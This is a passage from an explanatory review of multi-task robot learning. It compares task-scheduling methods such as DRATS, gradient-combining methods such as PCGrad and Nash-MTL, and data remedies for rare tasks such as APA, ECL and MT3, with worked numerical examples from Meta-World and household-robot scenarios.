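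These tasks have no test of success, so the targets were the highest returns observed. It's a little surprising that DRATS gave the ant so much practice, since the ant could have had a low target and therefore a small gap. A few unusually good attempts may have kept its target well above its average return.

### Ten and fifty tasks for a robot arm

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. MT10 uses ten of them, including pushing an object, opening a drawer and inserting a peg, and MT50 uses all 50. Corrado and colleagues trained 20 policies per method on MT10 and 10 per method on MT50. DRATS had the highest average return on both, mainly because it had higher returns on the hardest tasks.

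On MT10, most of the difference came from pushing, inserting a peg, and picking up an object and placing it. DRATS shifted practice to these tasks from the start. After 6 million steps, its returns were higher than those uniform sampling reached by the end of training. On MT50, it gave hard tasks such as disassembly two to three times as much practice as the other methods did, and got much higher returns on them. It also raised the average return of two network designs made for multi-task learning.

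These benchmarks show little sign that improving worst-task performance lowers average performance. Performance on easy tasks reaches its ceiling early in training, so shifting practice to harder tasks barely reduces it. The reduction might be larger if a developer stopped training before the easy tasks reached that ceiling.

Corrado and colleagues prefer reporting returns to success rates because a policy that always succeeds can still improve by finishing faster. They also plot average success rates for MT10 and MT50, but their main worst-task comparison uses returns. Because finishing faster raises returns, DRATS may keep practising a task to speed it up when an owner would prefer more reliable folding.

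### Why the other schedules neglect or forget hard tasks

Learning progress is near zero both for a task the policy has mastered and for one it can't begin to do. Suppose normalised returns are steady at 0.95 on fetching and 0.05 on folding, while tidying has just improved from 0.40 to 0.45. Fetching and folding both score 0, and tidying scores 0.05. DRATS, with a target of 1 for each task, would give folding the most practice. On MT10, learning progress and learning potential at first concentrated on easy tasks such as opening and closing a window. On MT50, neither did better than uniform sampling. Learning potential probably did no better because the low return of a policy that always fails can be predicted quite accurately.

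T3S uses the speed of learning in the opposite way, giving more practice to tasks that are improving slowly, as well as to those that are far from finished. If two tasks have the same gap, DRATS gives them the same softmax share, while T3S gives more practice to the slower one. This could help a task that needs long practice before it improves, or waste practice on one that the policy will never learn.

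Hard first finds the hard tasks, but its policy forgets them. When a task's return passes the threshold, its share of practice drops abruptly and performance on it collapses. The task then goes back into the practice set, and the policy has to learn it again. This happened on MT50 tasks including basketball and picking objects from a bin. DRATS lowers a task's share gradually as the gap closes and raises it again if the return falls.

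The comparison may be unfair to the original hard-first method, which *Hard Tasks First* (2024) introduced with better results on difficult Meta-World tasks. That version periodically resets parts of the network and learns from stored attempts, which helps it retain skills for tasks it no longer practises. Corrado and colleagues used an algorithm that discards old attempts after each update, so they left out the resets and let solved tasks return to the practice set. However, they used DRATS's learning curves to choose thresholds that would favour hard first. For learning progress and learning potential, the text and tables of their paper give different values of η in some cases, which makes it harder to judge how well those methods were tuned.

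Forgetting may also be a problem for DRATS, because it responds only after a task's return has dropped. Speckmann and Eimer (2025), in *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, found that schedules based on human spaced repetition worked less well for reinforcement learning. They suggest that some tasks differ in how the policy learns and retains them, and that a schedule based on performance alone can't account for this. The minimum share gives some protection against forgetting. Corrado and colleagues used batches of 200 attempts for MT10 and 1,000 for MT50, so a task at the minimum got about five attempts per batch in both.

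### Extra practice or extra weight

A developer could also have the robot practise all tasks equally and multiply each task's returns by its DRATS share. On average, this updates the policy in the same direction as DRATS's resampling. The 2020 survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* likewise predicts that choosing tasks and weighting their losses will give similar results on average.

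Reweighting gives a noisier estimate than resampling. Suppose a batch has 100 attempts and folding should count for 70% of the update. Resampling gives about 70 folding attempts. Reweighting with ten equally practiced tasks gives about 10, and multiplies both their effect and their random errors by seven. If the attempts are independent and equally noisy, the standard error is about 2.6 times (√7) as large as with resampling.

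Corrado and colleagues tested this on the grid tasks, again with 50 runs. Reweighting needed much more practice than DRATS, and also more than uniform sampling without weights. It slowed learning on the easy tasks, which then helped less with the hard ones. The researchers also measured how many attempts each task needed for an equally accurate estimate of the best direction to change the policy. From the easiest task to the hardest, the ratio was 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4. Reaching that accuracy on all four tasks with equal practice would take 16 units of data, compared with 8.5 if each task got only what it needed.

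This result supports resampling more strongly in reinforcement learning than in imitation learning, where resampling creates no new data. But the test covered only four small tasks, so the advantage may be smaller for a robot arm.

In parallel work on language models, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how often the model solved them. They then gave hard groups either more weight or more attempts, keeping the total number of attempts the same. Each method raised the share of problems solved at least once in eight tries by an average of about 10% in relative terms.

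### Impossible targets, unlisted tasks and real robots

A target that is too high can waste most of the practice. Suppose the arm can't do one of ten tasks, perhaps because its gripper is too small. Success never passes 50%, so the target stays at its initial value and the gap stays near 1. If the other nine tasks have gaps of 0.05 and η is 8, the softmax gives the impossible task 99.6% of the practice. The minimum shares reduce this to 77.5%. With 50 tasks, η = 3 and the other gaps still at 0.05, the impossible task would get 26%.

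Hard first sets aside tasks that stay below a low threshold for too long and returns to them near the end of training. A developer using DRATS could lower the target by hand after checking that the task really is impossible and not just slow to learn. Corrado and colleagues also suggest lower targets when tasks conflict, to express which ones matter more. They acknowledge that a target estimated early in training may instead be too low, which leaves a task with too little practice.

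DRATS also needs a fixed list of tasks, so it cannot directly handle continuous variation, such as towels of every size. Corrado and colleagues propose a neural network that would choose from a continuous range of tasks, but leave this to later work.

All the experiments were in simulation. Meta-World's *Benchmark Descriptions* state that MT10 keeps object and goal positions fixed, which makes it much simpler than a home. DRATS needed 6 million steps, or 12,000 attempts of 500 steps, to overtake uniform sampling on MT10's hardest tasks. At a minute per attempt, including the time to put the objects back, that would take 200 hours on one real arm. Some tasks would also take longer per attempt than others, since refolding a pile of laundry takes longer than closing a drawer, but DRATS counts only the number of attempts.

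## Multi-task objectives for tasks that pull against each other

A training step that improves one task can make another worse, which researchers call gradient conflict. A better data mix or practice schedule changes how much each task contributes to training but doesn't address this conflict. Several methods try to limit the harm by combining the tasks' gradients differently, but researchers disagree about whether they work better than a plain weighted sum of the losses.

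### How one task's step can harm another

Suppose a policy has only two parameters and is learning to fetch and to fold. Fetching improves fastest if training moves the parameters in the direction (2, 0), which raises the first parameter and leaves the other alone. Folding improves fastest in the direction (−1, 1). Each direction is the gradient of the task's loss with its sign reversed. For a small step d, the improvement on a task with direction g is roughly proportional to the dot product

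g · d = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂

Two tasks conflict when the dot product of their directions is negative, meaning the directions are more than 90 degrees apart. The dot product also shows whether a step harms a task. Folding's direction is (−1, 1), so a step of (2, 0) makes folding worse because the dot product is 2 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −2.

Ordinary training with equal shares follows the average of the two directions, (0.5, 0.5). This step gains 1 on fetching and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 on folding. If fetching's direction were (20, 0), perhaps because its loss used a larger scale, the average would be (9.5, 0.5) and folding would lose 9.

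Conflict between gradients isn't always harmful. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out that averaging the gradients is the correct way to lower the average loss, even when they conflict. They expect trouble when the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the loss surface curves sharply. An ordinary gradient step then helps the dominant task less than the dot product predicts and harms the other task more. They often found these conditions together when a simulated arm was learning to reach and to press a button, but this analysis covered only those two tasks and the first 100 training iterations.

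### Five ways to choose the step

Yu and colleagues' own method, PCGrad, removes the part of each task's direction that opposes another task. If gᵢ · gⱼ is negative, it replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

where ‖gⱼ‖ is the length of gⱼ. Fetching's direction becomes (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1), which has no effect on folding. Folding's becomes (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1), which has no effect on fetching. Their average is (0.5, 1), and it helps both tasks. With more than two tasks, PCGrad compares each task with all the others in random order.

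The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the shortest weighted average of the original directions as its step. With weight w on fetching, the average is (3w − 1, 1 − w), which is shortest when w = 0.4. The step is then (0.2, 0.6), and both tasks gain 0.4.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, stay closer to the average objective. Their method, CAGrad, searches within a fixed distance of the average direction g₀ for the step that does most for the task that gains least:

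maximise over d the smallest gᵢ · d, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

Setting c to 0 gives ordinary training. With c = 0.25 the step is (0.375, 0.625), and with c = 0.5 it already points in the same direction as MGDA's step.

*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) introduced Nash-MTL, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing the benefits of an agreement. Among steps up to a given length, it takes the one that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the tasks' gains. Multiplying one task's gains by ten only adds a constant to this sum, so the scale of a task's loss doesn't affect the choice. In the example, the step is about (0.54, 1.31), and it would point in the same direction if fetching's gradient were (20, 0).

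The last method, *FAMO* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), aims to lower every task's loss by the same percentage. It divides each task's gradient by the task's current loss and then looks for the shortest combination, as MGDA does. If the loss is 2 on fetching and 1 on folding, the ideal step is (0.2, 0.4), which lowers both losses by the same percentage.

The table compares the steps. The split between the two gains is meaningful, but the lengths of the steps don't mean much because the developer sets the step size separately.

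| Method | Step | Gain on fetching | Gain on folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.25 | (0.375, 0.625) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.54, 1.31) | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| FAMO, losses of 2 and 1 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Using a separate gradient for every task takes a lot of computation and memory, because a developer with K tasks has to compute and store K gradients at each step (*Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, 2025). FAMO avoids this by adjusting the task weights according to how much each loss changed after the previous step. Navon and colleagues found that updating Nash-MTL's task weights only once every few steps made training up to five times as fast on MT10, although performance sometimes dropped noticeably.

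### Weighting tasks by how far they are from their best

He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, adjust the tasks' weights much as group DRO does, but use excess loss to avoid favouring noisy tasks. Re-Mix has to train a reference policy to calculate excess loss. He and colleagues' method, ExcessMTL, estimates it during training from the shape of the loss. For a single parameter the estimate is

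excess loss ≈ ½ × slope² / curvature

Suppose a task's loss is 3 + x², where the 3 is noise that no policy can remove. At x = 0.4, the loss is 3.16, the slope is 0.8 and the curvature is 2. The estimate is ½ × 0.8² / 2 = 0.16, which is exactly the part that training can still remove. In a network with millions of parameters, the exact curvature takes too much computation, so ExcessMTL approximates it from past gradients.

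He and colleagues tested ExcessMTL on image problems in which one task had corrupted labels. One problem had four tasks, each with a different kind of picture, such as clip art or product photographs. When the labels of the product photographs were completely random, the other adaptive methods, including group DRO and MGDA, failed on the clean tasks as well. ExcessMTL was the least affected.

The estimate could be misleading for a robot that hasn't begun to learn a task. If the policy never succeeds, it may get almost no useful gradient, so the slope and the estimated excess loss would both be close to zero. The task would then lose weight even though a much better policy exists.

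### Why balanced steps don't protect an unknown user

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one task without doing worse on another. The household robot has three candidate policies (Fetch-first, Balanced and Fold-first). Among these three, each is Pareto optimal, yet Ben's success rate ranges from 26.3% to 47.5% across them. Navon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to choose among Pareto-optimal solutions without knowing what users prefer.

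| Method | Aim |
|---|---|
| PCGrad | Steps without conflict, with no control over which Pareto point training reaches |
| MGDA | Any Pareto point |
| CAGrad | Progress for the task that gains least at each step, on the way to a low average loss |
| Nash-MTL | A Pareto point, with balanced gains on the way |
| FAMO | Equal percentage progress on all tasks |
| ExcessMTL | The smallest possible worst-case excess loss |

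The earlier example with one parameter x shows that some of these aims guarantee little. The loss is x² on task A and (x − 1)² on task B, so every x from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal, and between those limits the two gradients point in opposite directions. If training starts at x = 0.1, no step helps both tasks, so PCGrad, MGDA and Nash-MTL leave x there, with a loss of 0.81 on task B.

CAGrad does move on, because with c below 1 it stops only where the slope of the average loss is zero. When the tasks have equal shares, that point is x = 0.5, which also minimizes the worst-task loss. But if A's loss were 4x², CAGrad would stop at x = 0.2, where B's loss is higher than at the group DRO solution.

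FAMO's equal progress doesn't close the relative gaps between tasks either. If training halves every loss, a task that started with four times the loss of another still has four times the loss. FAMO can also stop wherever the sum of the logarithms of the losses is lowest. In the example with x² and (x − 1)², the sum is lowest close to x = 0 and x = 1, where one task has a loss near 0 and the other has a loss of about 1.

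ExcessMTL comes closest to protecting a user whose mix of tasks is unknown, since it keeps every task near its own best loss. But a user who mostly asks for a hard task can still get a low success rate. Guaranteeing a minimum success rate for every possible mix requires raising the lowest success rate on any task, and none of the six methods has that as its objective.

### The case for a plain weighted sum

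Yu and colleagues reported that a policy trained with PCGrad on Meta-World's simulated arm solved all ten tasks in MT10 and about 70% of the 50 tasks in MT50, while ordinary shared policies learned less than half of each set. If the comparison was fair, gradient conflict was limiting the ordinary policies.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) questions whether specialized methods such as PCGrad and MGDA are better than simply adding up the task losses. The researchers summed the losses with equal weights and used standard techniques from single-task learning: a larger store of past attempts, a penalty on large parameters and a more stable way of rescaling rewards. On MT10, the plain sum then performed as well as PCGrad and MGDA. On MT50, PCGrad's average success rate was slightly but not significantly higher than the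 plain sum's. One MT50 run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Kurin and colleagues found the same on three image problems and offered a partial explanation. Methods such as MGDA and PCGrad can stop at points where training on the plain sum of the losses would continue, and PCGrad also adds randomness when there are more than two tasks. Both effects reduce overfitting, which ordinary regularisation can do with less computation. When they removed regularisation from a problem with 40 facial attributes, training on the plain sum quickly brought every task's training loss close to its best value. The network could therefore fit all the tasks despite any conflict between them, and the remaining difficulty was with new examples.

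In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also found no improvement over traditional optimisation in large experiments on language and vision tasks. Kurin and colleagues attribute this result to Xin and colleagues' tuning of the weights of the sum. Together, the two results are a strong argument for trying a plain or tuned sum before anything more complicated.

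Kurin and colleagues compared average success rates on Meta-World, so their results are less informative about the worst-served task. A developer could tune the weights for worst-task performance instead, but 50 tasks have 49 independent weights, which is too many to search by trial and error. *AutoScale* (2025) proposes choosing the weights using measurements such as the angles between gradients and the differences in their size.

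### Where equal weights fall short

Kurin and colleagues didn't test CAGrad or Nash-MTL, and they acknowledge that the plain sum may do worse in some settings. Some evidence from other fields fits this caveat. On the problem with four kinds of pictures, He and colleagues found that most adaptive methods beat equal weights when one task had noisy labels. On a set of indoor scenes, equal weights neglected the task with the smallest loss even when the labels were clean.

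Navon and colleagues tested Nash-MTL on predicting 11 properties of molecules. The plain sum was on average 178% worse than separate models for each property, PCGrad 126% worse, CAGrad 113% worse and Nash-MTL 62% worse. But a simple baseline that is unaffected by differences in scale was only 78% worse, so scale explains most of the gap between the plain sum and Nash-MTL. This agrees with Kurin and colleagues' experience that rescaling rewards matters a lot.

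A weighted sum also has a theoretical limit because, as with group DRO, there may be no fixed weights that select the policy with the best worst-task performance. He et al. cite a result that a weighted sum tends to miss balanced solutions when the network is small, so the objection to complicated methods is weaker for a policy small enough to run on a cheap computer.

The newest studies haven't settled the dispute. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) argues against fixed weights and reports a conflict rate of 53.8% between writing reports and meeting clinical constraints. The gradients of two unrelated tasks would conflict about half the time by chance, so this rate is hard to interpret without knowing how large the conflicts were. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) reports matching or exceeding the results of gradient-combining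 methods on image tasks with weak conflict, without their extra computation. In robotics, *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) applies a version of PCGrad to the separate reward terms of a single task, which can also conflict.

### More capacity and partly separate parameters

Conflicting gradients do lasting harm only if no single setting of the parameters minimizes the loss on every task. In the example with x, suppose the policy has a second parameter, y, that affects only task B. The losses become x² on A and (x + y − 1)² on B. At x = 0.1 and y = 0 the gradients still conflict, but raising y improves B without affecting A. With any positive weights on the two losses, training can reach x = 0 and y = 1, where both losses are zero.

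Several network designs provide task-specific parameters. The simplest gives each task its own final layer. PaCo builds each task's parameters from a shared set and a short list of numbers specific to the task. Soft Modularization routes different tasks through different parts of the network, and MOORE combines several expert subnetworks that learn distinct features. DRATS can be used with these designs.

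In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) asked whether specialized multi-task architectures help because of their structure or because they have more parameters. They widened a plain three-layer network until it was about as large as PaCo, Soft Modularization or MOORE, and trained each version ten times on MT10 and MT50. The plain network matched or outperformed the specialized architectures of similar size. Widening it further improved performance, with diminishing returns.

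The extra size mattered most in the critic, the network that estimates future returns while the policy is learning. On MT10, a critic with layers 1,024 units wide and a smaller policy did about as well as when both were large, but shrinking the critic's layers to 400 or 200 units caused a substantial drop. The critic isn't needed after training, so a developer may be able to train with a large one without putting a larger computer in a household robot. However, these tasks had no camera images, and a policy that has to interpret images may need to be larger.

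When McLean and colleagues trained larger networks on few tasks, the networks showed signs of losing the ability to keep learning. Adding tasks reduced this problem. The researchers reported performance as interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and so can't show whether the worst task improved. They didn't measure gradient conflict, so the larger networks' gains could have come from better return estimates, less interference, or both.

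Separate parameters are a disadvantage when a task has little data. Shared layers can learn what a bottle looks like from every task that involves bottles, but a part of the network reserved for a task with five demonstrations is trained on only those five. A wider shared network or a small separate final layer is therefore probably a safer first attempt than a largely separate policy.

### Telling conflict from a lack of data

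A developer can investigate a weak task by training a policy on that task alone. Suppose the shared policy succeeds at 40% of folding attempts. Comparing that rate with the success rate of a policy trained only on folding suggests what to check next.

| Folding trained alone | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Sharing harms folding | A wider network, separate parameters or a different weight |
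| 40% | Folding lacks data or is hard | More or better demonstrations |
| 20% | Other tasks help folding | Keep sharing, and add folding data |

The comparison is fair only if the specialist has the same folding demonstrations, the same kind of network and about as many training updates on folding. In reinforcement learning, it also needs the same number of folding attempts. In the earlier example, folding took 9 million attempts to learn but got only 4 million when 12 million were shared equally among the tasks. A specialist given all 12 million would master folding, which would wrongly suggest that conflict between tasks was the problem. A specialist given 4 million would still fall short, correctly indicating too little practice. Corrado and colleagues argue that earlier research mostly blamed conflict for uneven learning and paid too little attention to lack of practice.

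A fair comparison between shared and separate policies can show that sharing hurts performance, but not why. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, separately trained policies eventually solved all ten MT10 tasks, so the ordinary shared policy's failure wasn't caused by impossible tasks. Kurin and colleagues later trained a shared policy that performed as well as one trained with PCGrad, without removing conflicts between the tasks' gradients. The original failure may therefore have been due largely to unstable training and badly scaled rewards. A developer whose separately trained policy outperforms the shared one should first check the scale of the losses or rewards, then try a wider network, and compute separate gradients for every task only if the gap remains.

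If the specialist does no better than the shared policy, the developer can retrain the specialist on half of the folding demonstrations. A large drop in its success rate suggests that more demonstrations would help. If the rate barely changes, more demonstrations of the same kind probably won't help much, and the difficulty may lie in the task, the robot's hand or the quality of the demonstrations.

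## When a rare task needs more data, not more weight

If a task has only five demonstrations, the easiest remedy is to sample them more often during training. This requires no new recordings, but it can only help the policy learn what those five contain.

Suppose a bottle can stand anywhere along a 50-centimetre shelf, and the policy works if the bottle is within 3 centimetres of a demonstrated position. Each demonstration then covers 6 centimetres. Five at random positions cover about 47% of the shelf on average, since some overlap. Ten cover 72% and twenty cover 92%. Sampling the original five ten times as often during training leaves coverage at 47%. On a table, where the bottle's position can vary in two directions and its angle can vary too, five demonstrations cover far less.

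Repeating the five recordings during training helps only until the policy can reproduce them. After that, giving them extra weight has almost no effect, just as it had almost no effect on the image networks that had memorised their rare examples.

### A trial of resampling

Zhu and colleagues tested resampling on their long-tailed dataset of ten simulated tasks, in which the most common task has 46 demonstrations and racking a wine bottle has five. They drew a demonstration of task j with probability

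pⱼ = nⱼ^q / (n₁^q + … + n₁₀^q)

where nⱼ is the number of demonstrations of the task. With q = 1, each task keeps its original share, and with q = 0 all tasks would have equal shares. The shares in the table follow from the formula.

| q | Share of most common task | Share of wine-rack task | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no resampling) | 29.9% | 3.2% | 26.5% |
| 0.75 | 23.9% | 4.5% | 25.1% |
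| 0.5 | 18.4% | 6.1% | 25.1% |
| 0.25 | 13.8% | 7.9% | 27.1% |

Each average comes from about 900 attempts, which gives a chance error of roughly 1.5 points, so these results are compatible with no effect. They also don't show what happened to the worst task, because each figure is an average over all ten. If the wine-rack task had gone from 0% to 6% and nothing else had changed, the average would have risen by the same 0.6 points as in the last row. The trial also didn't go as far as giving the tasks equal shares.

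### Why learned weights helped in other studies

ProMix, by contrast, raised success in the worst domain by 17 points without new demonstrations. Its average also rose, so the averaging in the resampling trial can't fully explain the difference.

The size of the smallest group probably matters more. Even ProMix's smallest domain has about 294 training recordings, so a policy can train on them for a long time before it runs out of new positions and movements to learn from. Simple rebalancing helped somewhat with hundreds of recordings in the rare domains. When Sima and colleagues replaced size-proportional shares with equal ones, a change that depends only on the counts, the worst domain gained four points.

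Weights based on excess loss raised the worst domain much further. They can direct training to domains where the policy lags behind its reference model, whereas a rule based on counts favours every rare task. In the ten-task benchmark, success at pushing a plate fell by only three points when its demonstrations were cut from 39 to 9, so drawing those nine more often could recover little.

Weighting tasks by excess loss probably wouldn't help a task with only five demonstrations, though. If the reference and the new policy both memorise the recordings, both losses and the difference between them are near zero, so the task gets little weight however often the robot fails at it. Early stopping can limit the memorising, but it doesn't add bottle positions to the data. Neither Hejna and colleagues nor Sima and colleagues varied the size of the smallest group while keeping everything else the same,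 so it's unclear how much each explanation contributes.

### Making new approaches from old recordings

Zhu and colleagues looked for a remedy in how the robot approaches the object, where long-tailed data had raised the tail tasks' risk of failure about fourfold, compared with 1.6 times for the later movements. Both figures are geometric means over seven tasks, and the approach figures range from 1.4 for the ketchup to about 15 for the soup. The soup figure is uncertain because the balanced policy failed only about two of 90 approaches to the soup.

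Averaging the outcomes of all attempts at the seven tail tasks gives a less dramatic picture:

| Outcome | Balanced data | Long-tailed data |
|---|---|---|
| Failed during the approach | 13% | 44% |
| Failed later | 44% | 41% |
| Succeeded | 43% | 15% |

Failures in the later movements look stable only because fewer attempts reached them. The approach deteriorated most, but if every approach had succeeded with the long-tailed policy, and the later movements had worked at the same rate as before, average success on the tail tasks would have risen from 15% to only about 19%.

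Their remedy, approaching-phase augmentation (APA), gives tail tasks some of the variety in the head tasks' recordings:

1. Take a successful head-task demonstration and cut out the part before the gripper closes on the object.
2. Replace the object with one from a tail task, in the same position. In simulation, the software swaps the object and renders the scene again. For a real robot, one program finds the object in each camera image and another paints the new one over it.
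3. Label the new recording "approach the wine bottle", and rewrite the instructions of the original demonstrations so that they also begin with an approach. Then train on everything together.

A recording of an arm reaching for a bowl thus becomes a recording of an arm reaching for a bottle, in a place where nobody demonstrated reaching for one. The new recording ends before contact, so the method doesn't have to reproduce the physics of grasping. Some details may still be wrong. For example, an arm that stops at the right height for a bowl's rim could be too low for a bottle's neck.

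On the ten simulated tasks, average success rose from 26.5% to 36.1%. The new recordings alone gave 26.9%, and the rewritten instructions alone gave 26.0%, so nearly all of the gain required both. Six new recordings per task worked best. With nine, the average fell to 32.0%, perhaps because too much of the training data then stopped halfway through a task.

The gain is larger than better approaches on the tail tasks could produce alone. Perfect approaches on all seven tail tasks, with nothing else changed, would have raised the ten-task average to about 30%. The rest of the gain must have come from better movements after the approach or from the head tasks, which Zhu and colleagues say also improved.

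They then trained π0 on six real tasks with 4 to 20 demonstrations each. APA raised average success from 39.1% to 54.1%. With 20 attempts per task, this difference is slightly more than twice its standard error. When Chen and colleagues applied APA in their own simulations, the gain was smaller, from 40.8% to 44.8%, and success at putting the wine bottle on the cabinet fell from 38.1% to 20.9%. A developer who uses APA should therefore test every task afterwards, including the ones APA is meant to help.

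### Counterfactual training

Chen and colleagues reuse existing recordings instead of creating new ones. Their method, Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning (ECL), uses each training image twice, once intact and once with the most relevant parts hidden. It aims to stop the policy from making a movement from a common task when it can't locate the requested object.

To choose those parts, ECL combines two measurements from inside the network: how strongly each patch of the image is linked to the instruction, and how strongly it is linked to the predicted movement. It multiplies the two and hides the top 10% of patches. The policy then predicts a movement from each version of the image, and ECL computes

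contrast = intact prediction − 0.3 × masked prediction

Suppose the right movement scores 2 and a head-task habit scores 1. If hiding the object changes neither score, their contrasts are 1.4 and 0.7, so the right movement's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.7. If hiding the object lowers only the right movement's score, to 0, the contrasts are 2 and 0.7, and the lead grows to 1.3. Training the contrast to match the demonstrated movement therefore favours policies whose choice depends on seeing the object.

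ECL adds this loss to the ordinary imitation loss and a small loss on the masked prediction. The contrast loss counts most for rare tasks, with a weight of

rᵢ = (N_max − Nᵢ) / (N_max − N_min)

where Nᵢ is the number of demonstrations of task i. In the ten-task dataset, a task with 46 demonstrations has a weight of 0, one with 19 has 0.66 and one with five has 1. After training, the robot uses only the intact image, so it runs no slower than before. Training is slower, however. The logs show 10.3 hours for ECL and 5.9 for ordinary training.

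The next table gives average success for MiniVLA, with the ten tasks divided by how many demonstrations they have in the long-tailed dataset.

| Tasks | Demonstrations each | Long-tailed data | With APA | With ECL | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 19 to 46 | 60% | 69% | 75% | 69% |
| 4 to 6 | 9 to 15 | 47% | 57% | 65% | 58% |
| 7 to 10 | 5 to 8 | 21% | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| All ten | 5 to 46 | 41% | 45% | 53% | 57% |

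For tasks with at least nine demonstrations, ECL did better than training on the balanced dataset. For the four rarest tasks, it closed only about a quarter of the gap to the balanced dataset, and most of that gain came from putting the wine bottle on the cabinet, where the success rate rose from 38.1% to 54.3%. On the wine-rack task, success rose from 0% to 2.4%, which an owner would hardly notice, whereas it reached 26.2% when the policy had 38 demonstrations of the task.

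Chen and colleagues say that success on the three rarest tasks rose from 11.3% to 23.5%, but 11.3% is the result with APA. Ordinary training on the same data reached 16.2%, so ECL improved on ordinary training by about seven points rather than twelve.

They also tested MiniVLA on two real arms, with 50 attempts at each of six tasks, comparing ECL with APA but not with ordinary training. Average success was 25.7% with ECL and 17.3% with APA on the first arm, and 26.0% and 19.3% on the second. For inserting a plug, which had 13 demonstrations, success was 4% with APA and 6% with ECL on both arms. Putting a water bottle in a box had only nine demonstrations, but ECL raised success from 6% to 18% on the first arm and from 2% to 12% on the second, so the number of demonstrations alone doesn't predict which tasks ECL can help. A separate test on the first arm compared ECL with ordinary training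 on a single task, putting a block into a box, in scenes with between 5 and 50 demonstrations each. Average success was 34.3% with ECL and 28.5% with ordinary training.

### Replaying one demonstration

All these methods train a network to work out from examples how a movement should change when the object moves. A robot can calculate much of that change instead. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, researchers at Imperial College London did this with a method called Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3). It stores the demonstrations and works as follows:

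1. Use the instruction to find all stored demonstrations of the requested skill.
2. Choose the one whose object is most similar to the present object in shape and pose (its position and orientation).
3. Estimate how the object has moved or turned since the demonstration, and move the gripper to the corresponding starting position.
4. Replay the recorded movement from there.

If a mug stands 20 centimetres further left than it did in the demonstration and faces the other way, the robot shifts and turns the recorded movement to match. One demonstration can therefore cover positions that an ordinary policy would need many demonstrations to learn. To add a task, the robot stores another recording and needs no retraining.

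With three demonstrations per task, MT3 had a higher success rate across 12 tasks than any of four alternatives had with 50. A larger experiment used one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks, all recorded in 17 hours. The robot attempted each task twice and succeeded in 78.25% of attempts. On another 100 tasks with unfamiliar objects, it succeeded in 68%.

Two attempts per task are too few to find the worst of 1,000 tasks, but the failures follow a pattern. Wiping, stirring, placing and grasping usually succeeded more than 80% of the time, because a small error in position rarely matters. Inserting plugs and hanging small keys need millimetre accuracy, and the robot couldn't correct itself once the replay had begun. A wrong estimate of the object's pose caused 23.9% of failures, an unsuitable demonstration 22.3%, and failure to separate the object from its surroundings in the image 19.5%.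 Another 20.2% came from tasks in which the robot was already holding an object, because its grip could differ from the one in the demonstration.

Folding cloth was also difficult because the robot has to respond to how the material moves, so retrieval probably wouldn't solve Ben's laundry problem. Each task in the experiment was a single interaction, whereas racking a bottle takes at least two, grasping and placing. If each worked 78% of the time independently, both would work about 61% of the time.

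Retrieval's advantage also shrinks with more data. In the experiment with 12 tasks, methods that split the movement into two phases improved quickly up to ten demonstrations per task and levelled off near 50, while the ordinary single policy was still improving. MT3 can't blend two demonstrations or transfer what it learns from one task to another. Because the instruction identifies the task, a developer might therefore use MT3 for rare tasks that tolerate small errors and keep the shared policy for the rest. Nobody in these studies tested this combination.

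### Where to spend new demonstrations

If the only option left is to record more demonstrations, the developer has to divide a limited budget among the tasks. The most useful number for this is the expected gain in success per new demonstration, which can differ greatly between two tasks that fail equally often.

In this example, the household robot has 600 demonstrations of fetching, 300 of tidying and 100 of folding, and requests arrive in the same proportions. Its success rates are 95%, 90% and 40%, respectively. Each task's failure rate is assumed to follow the power law a × N^(−b), where N is the number of demonstrations of that task and b = 0.5 for fetching and tidying. The developer can collect 100 more demonstrations, but doesn't know whether folding improves as fast as the other tasks (b = 0.5) or very slowly (b = 0.05).

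| Task that gets all 100 | Its success rate | Gain in average | Gain for worst task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | 95% → 95.4% | 0.2 points | 0 |
| Tidying | 90% → 91.3% | 0.4 points | 0 |
| Folding, b = 0.5 | 40% → 57.6% | 1.8 points | 17.6 points |
| Folding, b = 0.05 | 40% → 42.0% | 0.2 points | 2.0 points |

In the fast case, folding is the best choice for both average and worst-task performance, even though it makes up only a tenth of requests. In the slow case, the two aims conflict because tidying raises the average more.

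Recording time also matters. If a folding demonstration takes four times as long to record as a tidying one, the time needed for 100 folding demonstrations would yield 400 new tidying demonstrations, which would add 1.0 point to the average. Folding would still add more in the fast case.

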